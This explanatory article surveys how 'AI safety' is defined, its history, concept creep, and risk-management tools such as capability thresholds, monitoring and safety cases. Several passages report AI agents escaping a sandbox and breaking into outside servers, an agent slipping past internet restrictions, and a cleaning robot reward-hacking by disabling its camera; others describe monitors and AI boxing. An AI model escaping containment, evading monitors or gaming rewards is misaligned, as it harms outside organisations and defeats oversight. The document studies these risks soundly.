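# What "AI safety" covers: managing risk in advance, from worsened social problems to threats to humanity

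## What the term AI safety refers to

AI safety is the effort to foresee how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause harm and to act before the harm happens or spreads. Researchers, companies and governments use the term for dangers that differ enormously in size, and they disagree about which dangers it covers.

The dangers fall into three kinds. Some are existing problems that AI makes worse, such as fraud. A criminal with a text generator can write convincing scam messages in greater numbers and in languages the criminal does not speak. Others are social and economic effects without a close historical parallel, such as the automation of so much office work that employment and wages fall across whole economies. The third kind is threats to humanity itself. The usual example is a future AI system that is more capable than people and permanently escapes their control. In *Managing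 extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for attention to a similar range of dangers, from ongoing harms that AI amplifies to the largest risks, which require early preparation.

The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, although systematic data on their frequency and severity are scarce. It reports no effect on overall employment so far, only signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about future effects on employment. For dangers from more capable future systems, the report relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

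Other schemes sort the same dangers differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups them by cause: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that arise from widespread deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses five areas. By its assessment, misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems have already caused considerable real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Grouping by cause rather than consequence can put dangers of very different sizes in the same category. Misuse, for example, includes both scam messages and engineered pathogens.

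### Basic vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules that programmers write by hand. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as summarising text and writing computer code, while a narrow model does one, such as playing chess. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may use tools to search the web, create files or hand work to other agents.

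Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so a model can drop out of the category without changing.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but the two groups may intend different things. A chatbot that writes a scam letter on request does what its user wants but probably not what its developer wants. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore does not specify whose intentions count, and allows for those of particular communities or society as a whole.

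Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Loss of control, which can occur without anyone intending harm, means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broke into the servers of several outside organisations. Those agents were acting outside their developer's direction, but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control for a scenario to count as loss of control.

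Harm is damage to people, property, the environment, institutions or rights, though people dispute which of these should count. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If a medical chatbot sometimes invents dosages, the invented dosage is the hazard, and the poisoning of a patient who follows it is the harm. The risk depends on how often patients would follow such advice and how badly it would injure them. A minor harm that is nearly certain and a terrible one that is very unlikely may therefore deserve similar attention, and much of the disagreement over priorities in AI safety starts with comparing such risks.

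An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity", in the words of *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe but lose any say over their future. Catastrophic risk is the wider term, for very large-scale harm from which humanity might still recover. Usage is inconsistent here too, as the World Internet Conference puts both kinds of risk under a single heading.

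### Three published definitions

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of technical problems that became an early agenda for the field. The paper covers only accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can go wrong in three ways. First, the designer may set the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its own camera, and one rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase on the way. Second, the designer may have the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, since the robot cannot ask the staff about every object before throwing it out. Third, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, as when the robot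 experiments by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, or carries habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that such scenarios sometimes led to imprecise speculation.

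Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation, similarly defines AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that aims to find the "causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems" and to build tools that make the systems safe and reliable. The overview that opens CSET's series on the subject divides the work into robustness (the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (human operators can analyse and understand it) and specification (its behaviour matches the designer's intentions). The overview focuses on technical solutions and leaves out operator training and the integration of AI into existing networks, though it acknowledges that both deserve substantial attention. Whether a problem falls under CSET's definition therefore depends on its remedy as well as its cause. If a patient suffers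 because an untrained nurse misread a correct output, the remedy is training, which is outside AI safety in this sense.

Wikipedia's definition is the broadest of the three that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *What Is AI Safety?*. It describes AI safety as an interdisciplinary field concerned with "preventing accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences arising from AI systems". The definition explicitly includes misuse, and "other harmful consequences" has no obvious limit.

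The differences are easiest to see with cases. The verdicts below follow from the wording of each definition, and some are open to argument.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | CSET | Wikipedia's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning robot breaks a vase | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| A hiring model rejects qualified women because of skewed training data | Fits the wording, but the paper sets fairness aside | Inside, if the designer did not intend it | Inside |
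| A criminal uses a chatbot to write scam messages | Outside | Doubtful | Inside, as misuse |
| Firms replace office staff with AI that works as intended | Outside | Outside | Inside, as a harmful consequence |
| A highly capable system pursues an unintended goal and nobody can stop it | Inside | Inside | Inside |

None of the three definitions refers to the size of the harm. The two technical ones include both the broken vase and the end of human control, because both harms begin with a system doing something its designer did not intend. They exclude mass unemployment, however large, if the machines that cause it work properly. A "narrow" definition of AI safety can therefore be one that covers only certain causes of harm or one that covers only very large harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI,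 against narrower ones centred on future catastrophes or on safety engineering.

### Safety and security

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security by whether there is an adversary. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) call for the same distinction in AI. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

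They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message by accident, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number from the text he receives. If the two numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum works well against noise, but it is useless against Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, a similar number that can be computed only with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the text, but she cannot produce the matching number without the key.

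The same holds for AI systems. An error that occurs once in a million ordinary uses may be tolerable as an accident, but an attacker can search for the input that triggers it and use that input every time. A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that drives well until someone hacks it remotely, and a medical system that keeps its data secure but is unsafe because of its built-in biases. Safety and security also depend on each other, since someone who hijacks the car can crash it.

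Definitions of AI safety differ on whether it covers misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserves "security" for protection against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Lin and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by intent, so they count it as a security matter when an attacker words a prompt so that a chatbot bypasses its filters and produces malicious code. They concede that particular cases of misuse can be hard to classify. The broader usage has become common in policy, so "safety" in an official document may include protection against attackers.

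### Why the boundary matters

Two research communities work on harms from AI. The AI safety community, which took shape around alignment and the risks of very capable systems, studies how to test, interpret and control models. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this community to philosophical work on existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risk as a moral priority. The AI ethics community draws on social science and applied ethics, and works mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and present harms. Its papers also discuss effects on labour conditions and the environment much more often than safety papers do, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

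Which of these people count as safety experts matters outside universities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, and who takes part when politicians discuss the subject. A government that asks for advice on AI safety and understands the term as CSET does will hear from machine learning engineers and probably not from labour economists. Similarly, the definition a foundation adopts for its AI safety budget may determine whether a study of biased hiring software is eligible before anyone reads the proposal.

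The size of the field depends on how AI safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, each into one class. The share classed as safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But that class included only work on highly capable systems, and research on the robustness of narrow or already deployed models went into a separate class. CSET's definition, which has robustness as one of its three categories, would give a larger figure for the same papers.

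Companies make similar choices in the frameworks that state when a dangerous capability requires them to add safeguards. Silva writes that most of these frameworks have triggers for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

In law, the choice of words can determine which risks create duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for risks that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, and lists labour market disruption among them. The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for risks tied to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A wave of job losses caused by many modest systems would be a systemic risk in the report's sense, but it is hard to see how it could be one under the Act.

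## How the term came to cover so many concerns

The fear that machines might escape human control is decades older than the phrase "AI safety". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first scientific, rather than fictional, discussion of the danger to the years after 1950. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, reports that Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in the 1970s about such machines "rendering humans redundant".

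Other computer scientists worried about the ordinary programs of their day. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked what an autonomous program should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They warned that society would reject such programs without "some credible means of making them safe".

### Friendly AI

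Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000. Its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and for some years it usually said "friendly" for what others would call "safe".

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought such systems might quickly improve themselves far past the human level. He described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity".

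He argued that designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such tricks would fail in the long term. They should also assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The machine's own goals therefore had to be good. This makes "friendly" a stronger requirement than "safe", since a machine that never does anything is safe but benefits nobody.

### Who coined "AI safety"

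The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the university, with having "literally coined the term". The claim rests on a talk he gave in 2011 and published two years later. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), proposes a new field called "AI Safety Engineering", but two sentences later it mentions a common theme in "AI safety research", as if readers already knew the phrase. It also suggests that advocacy by groups such as the Singularity Institute may have helped bring the topic into mainstream publications. Bill Hibbard, another early writer on superintelligent machines, had written about "producing safe AI" in his 2003 *SIAI critique*. Yampolskiy therefore has a good claim to having coined "AI Safety Engineering" but a weak claim to "AI safety", whose first user remains uncertain.

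Yampolskiy argued against machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements. He wrote that people disagree about ethics, so no single code could satisfy everyone, and that a machine with human-like morals would sometimes behave as badly as humans do. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding". In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, he compared this with product design, where the designer worries only about product liability. For example, a military drone might find possible targets by itself, but a person would have to decide whether to fire.

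One of his proposals was to confine a superintelligent AI and ask it only "safe questions", meaning questions that people could answer without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, so it has little room for a hidden message, and bad advice leaves the scientist no worse off than an unlucky guess.

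The method resembles ordinary engineering, but the danger Yampolskiy had in mind was extinction. He thought that machines with general intelligence could outcompete people in every domain, and he wanted review boards with the power to restrict research that might lead to such machines. Muehlhauser considered safety engineering and machine ethics complementary. He thought constraints might be enough for limited systems, but that a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need goals that match what people want. Yampolskiy agreed that constraints could not make such a machine safe, and concluded that nobody should build one.

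MIRI (2014) also borrowed from engineering, quoting specialists on testing autonomous vehicles and other unmanned systems. As these systems react to more of their surroundings, testers can no longer check every state, so calling a system safe means only that it "appears to be safe" after a given amount of testing.

Other writers used "AI safety" only for the risk of extinction. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an undated forum post from before MIRI changed its name, estimated the value of persuading AI researchers to take the danger seriously. Its author put the risk from AI at 10% and guessed that 100 good papers, at a cost of $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers. Together, these figures give a 3% reduction in risk for $10 million, or three in a billion per dollar. The post concluded that a dollar would save a little over two of the seven billion people then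 alive, but its figures give 21. Several commenters objected that a researcher can care about safety and still not know how to build a safe machine.

### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

The subject reached a much wider public in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might overtake people. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, released an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including the leading AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The institute awarded $6.5 million in research grants the same year.

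The title did not contain the word "safety", but the attached list of priorities, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covered most of what the term would later include. The short-term priorities began with the effects of automation on jobs and inequality, then moved to legal questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The technical priorities came under four headings:

- Verification: did the engineers build the system right, so that it meets its formal specification?
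- Validity: did they build the right system, so that meeting the specification does not have unwanted consequences?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if the engineers got it wrong, can people still correct it once it is running?

The long-term priorities covered the same four questions for systems that might surpass people or modify themselves. The letter's signatories could therefore support the research without agreeing on how likely superintelligence was.

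In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast AI safety as a matter of preventing accidents in ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues named five problems and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase while cleaning (negative side effects) or turn off its camera so that it detects no mess (reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose). It might need to ask staff more questions than they have time to answer (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to clean (safe exploration), or use methods learned in an office on a factory floor, where they could be dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

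The vase shows how quickly a simple remedy runs into difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box straight across a room, breaking the vase on the way, and 8 points for a slower route around it. It will break the vase. The designer cannot list every object that the robot should leave alone, but can subtract points for changing the room at all:

*reward = task points − λ × d(s, s₀)*

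Here *s₀* is the state of the room at the start, *s* is its state at the end, *d* measures the difference between them, and *λ* sets how heavily the difference counts. The penalty for moving the box is the same on both routes, so it can be left out. If the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, the direct route is now worth only 5, and the robot goes around the vase.

The penalty also applies to changes that other people make. If a colleague puts a cup on the table, the robot loses points, so it has a reason to stop her. To fix this, Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the room as it is with the room as it would have been if the robot had stayed passive. The cup would be there in both cases, so the robot would lose points only for the vase it broke. But "passive" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving its arms while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

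A much more capable system would face the same problem, with larger side effects. People who feared superintelligence and people who wanted reliable robots could therefore work on the same questions. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable, by widening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. That is one insider's view of other people's motives. Amodei and colleagues gave a different but compatible reason: talk of extreme scenarios could make the discussion imprecise.

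The wider meaning soon became inconvenient for some of the people it had helped. According to the same account, researchers who cared mainly about extinction began to write "AI existential safety" to set their work apart. Others spoke of "alignment", which the insider, in a 2021 doctoral thesis, called the more popular and more specific term. Some also divided the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. The insider disliked this division because it implied that existential risk was far away, and because it grouped fairness research with work on car crashes, although different people did the two.

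In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues updated the 2016 technical agenda for larger models and divided the work into four areas: robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring for hidden or unexpected behaviour, alignment, and systemic safety. Systemic safety covered the wider setting in which people use models, including the use of machine learning to defend computer networks and to help officials make better decisions. Neither task involves correcting a faulty model, so the paper extended safety research beyond the accidents covered by the 2016 agenda.

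### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months people who had never followed the field were discussing its risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter mentioned propaganda, job automation and the loss of control of civilisation together.

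The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, narrowed the subject again on 30 May 2023 with a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction or propose any policy. This made it easier to sign, but leaves unclear what else the signatories agreed on.

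Meanwhile, others were widening the term. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) collects several examples from 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition, and its own list included accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and harms further up the supply chain, such as poor labour practices. In *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe also means reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. A discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit listed bias and labour market disruption alongside misuse and loss of control.

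### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of Haslam's examples is "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for children's repeated, intentional mistreatment of someone with less power. The word later spread to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet (horizontal creep), and to milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones (vertical creep).

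Fearnley and Habli measure how the meaning of "safety" has changed by starting from its definition in safety science, the discipline behind the engineering of aircraft, cars and power stations. In that field, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Some risk always remains, so people must judge how much is acceptable, which depends on the industry and the use. Harm to health traditionally means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. It can also include mental overload, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions.

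They give three reasons for this choice. Many authors treat AI safety as an extension of safety science. The definition underlies international standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which apply to many machines that now contain AI. And safety scientists broadly agree on what "safety" means.

From this baseline, AI safety has crept horizontally in two directions. The first is towards systemic injustice, such as a hiring system that disadvantages women or propaganda that weakens trust in elections. Fearnley and Habli say that safety scientists did not wholly ignore such matters but treated them as peripheral. The second is towards existential risk, which Fearnley and Habli consider a different kind of harm because it is not limited to physical destruction.

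Vertical creep, the extension of a term to less severe harms, has brought emotional and mental wellbeing into AI safety. Researchers have proposed tests of whether chatbots harm users' mental health, and have counted offensive language as a safety problem. Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable users is one cause, since a conversation that would barely affect most people may seriously affect someone with depression.

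Two pieces of their evidence are weaker than they appear. They report that over 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots deteriorated mentally. But the participants in the work they cite, *EmoAgent* by Qiu and colleagues (2025), were simulated users, so the figure is not a rate among real people. They also quote a ban in the EU's AI Act on manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm". That wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The final Act requires "significant harm", which can include serious effects on psychological health but probably not a passing low mood. Researchers have broadened what they count as AI safety, but the law has not broadened as much as the quotation suggests.

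Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the change is good overall. They see one benefit in risk management, because assessors who look only at a model's data and design miss harms that depend on its users and surroundings, and may also miss how one harm contributes to another. They see a second benefit in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry. When "safety" can mean many things, developers have to state which harms their argument covers. The developers of a companion chatbot, for example, would have to state whether their safety case covered emotional dependence or only dangerous advice.

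Fearnley and Habli identify conflict within the field as the main drawback of the term's breadth. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Both feared that safety would become too large a job and too vague an idea. Some researchers object instead to including existential risk, partly because they do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, and they ask authors to state which meaning of "AI safety"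 they are using.

### Where the widening began

The baseline suits an engineer who certifies vehicles, but AI researchers first used the word differently. Yudkowsky wrote about the future of humanity in 2001, and Yampolskiy wrote about extinction in the paper that proposed AI safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli cite neither of them, nor *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the earliest AI text they quote dates from 2020. Existential risk can look like a late addition only if the history leaves out Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's early work.

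Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. In the bullying example, people changed what they meant by a word. MIRI's early work covers existential risk while a standard for electronic systems does not, but this mainly shows that two groups used the word "safety" differently.

They attribute the term's gradual expansion to technical progress, as AI systems became more adaptable, interactive and widely used. That explains the concern with emotional wellbeing fairly well, because people could hardly become dependent on chatbots before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. It cannot explain the concern with existential risk, which Yudkowsky and others had raised two decades before ChatGPT, when no system had anything like the abilities they feared.

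In the community around MIRI, the term "AI safety" seems to have widened in the opposite direction, covering extinction first, then ordinary accidents, and later bias, unemployment and distress. The insider's account of 2015 supports this order, as does the need for a separate term, "existential safety", once "AI safety" had become too broad.

The case is incomplete, because Weld and Etzioni were already writing about safe programs in 1994 without reference to MIRI's concerns, and Yampolskiy and MIRI both borrowed from engineering. More likely, two older traditions came together under one name around 2015, and people concerned with social harms joined them in larger numbers after 2022. Counting dated uses of "AI safety" in papers, forums and official documents would test this better than selected quotations.

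The order in which the term took on these concerns matters because critics on different sides of the present dispute appeal to its original meaning. Tasioulas treated catastrophe as part of the core meaning and human rights as the addition. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), regret that existential risk has drawn attention away from decades of engineering work on reliable systems. Both complaints draw on real traditions, so the word's history does not settle which harms it should cover.

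## What managing risk in advance involves

To manage risk in advance, engineers in other fields identify hazards, estimate how likely and severe the resulting harms would be, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they reduce it. They then monitor the system in use and revise their assessments as they learn more. AI companies borrow from this tradition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among the standards that inform its approach.

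### The cycle in a small example

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The staff begin by listing hazards, because nobody will estimate or reduce a risk that is missing from the list. The chatbot could invent a dose, confuse two drugs with similar names, or fail during an emergency.

Next they estimate each risk, starting with the invented doses. The usual measure is expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions:

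*expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ*

Each *L* is the size of a possible loss and each *p* is its probability. Suppose the chatbot invents a dose in one answer out of 1,000, and nurses act on one invented dose in ten. Nine times out of ten, the resulting injury is minor and the extra care costs $2,000, but one time in ten it is serious and costs $200,000. Each question then has a 9 in 100,000 chance of leading to a minor injury and a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a serious one. The expected loss per question is therefore 0.00009 × $2,000 + 0.00001 × $200,000, or $2.18. At 100,000 questions a year, the expected loss is $218,000, of which the rare serious injuries account for $200,000.

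The hospital cannot determine by arithmetic alone whether $218,000 is acceptable. The managers may compare it with the harm that nurses cause when they look up doses by hand, or they may refuse to put a price on injuries at all. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves open who decides what is unacceptable.

If the managers want a lower risk, they can have software check each answer against a pharmacy database. Suppose the check costs $50,000 a year and catches 80% of the invented doses. The expected loss falls from $218,000 to $43,600, so the check saves much more than it costs. The hospital then logs errors. If it finds that the chatbot invents doses in one answer out of 200, five times as often as the staff assumed, the expected loss is back at $218,000 even with the check, and the managers have to go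 through the steps again.

Developers of frontier models repeat the cycle at several stages because the hazards change as a model moves from training to public use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protections against misuse once outsiders can use it.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.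 The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

AI companies often revise their safety rules after a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI was rewriting its main set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

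### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues use the term "if-then" commitment for a company's promise to take specified measures if tests find a specified dangerous ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three included conditions for halting development if the safeguards were insufficient, and tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

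OpenAI approached one of its thresholds in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, and that many workloads would stay paused until the company moved them to more secure environments.

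OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. A developer might do so because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. Decisions that depend on a model staying below a threshold therefore need a large safety margin.

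### Safety cases

A threshold requires action when tests find danger, while a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is acceptably safe before going ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI is only beginning.

A simplified safety case for training an agent in a sandbox might start with the claim that the agent will not damage outside systems. Three further claims could support it:

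- The agent cannot reach the internet. The evidence is a record of security engineers trying and failing to break out.
- If it does get out, staff will stop it within an hour. The evidence comes from drills in which engineers plant violations for the monitors to find.
- It can do little damage in an hour. The evidence is a set of tests of its hacking ability.

A critic can attack each claim separately. The last one, for example, looks weak for a model close to a critical cybersecurity threshold. Events can also disprove a claim. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. After a similar incident, the developer in the example would have to repair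 the first claim, or show that the other two are enough without it, before resuming training.

Bengio and colleagues favour safety cases partly because governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly, whereas developers already know their own systems. Governments would still set the limits of acceptable risk, employ experts to examine the arguments, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false. People who disagree about how advanced AI will become could still agree to require safety cases, since it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

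Companies have only partly adopted the idea. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in principle. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

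### The argument for acting early

Bengio and colleagues' first argument for early action is that AI is advancing quickly. When they wrote, spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient annually. Together, these gains increased effective computing power roughly tenfold each year. They also note that AI systems already helped to write software and design chips, which could speed up progress further.

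Protective measures take longer to develop than AI capabilities. Adding computing power is not enough to solve problems such as how to oversee a system that produces false but convincing answers, and some of these problems may need breakthroughs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and Bengio and colleagues think decades could be too long for AI. Competition makes waiting riskier, because a company that pays people to check its AI's decisions may lose business to one that does not.

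Bengio and colleagues conclude that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. In terms of the hospital example, preparation that costs *C* is worthwhile if *pL > C*, where *p* is the probability that it averts a loss of size *L*. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of preparing, *p* only has to exceed one in a thousand. They calculate neither *p* nor the ratio of *L* to *C*, so their conclusion is a judgement about orders of magnitude. It is most persuasive for irreversible losses, because nobody can learn from those and do better next time.

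The paper proposes strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Governments would prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy and, if necessary, halt work on them. The paper also calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

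### How much AI can change while a rule is made

METR's measurements show how quickly a rule could fall behind AI capabilities. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

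The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held, they would reach about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in a year and 2,700 hours (more than a year of full-time work) in two. If a legislature took two years to pass a rule drafted for the 27-hour systems, it would have to apply that rule to 2,700-hour systems.

This calculation extrapolates a trend and is not a forecast. A slightly slower doubling changes the result considerably. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would produce a 64-fold increase over two years. The estimates for single models are also imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) cites a range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. Earlier in 2026, the forum post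 *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing, but METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth a year.

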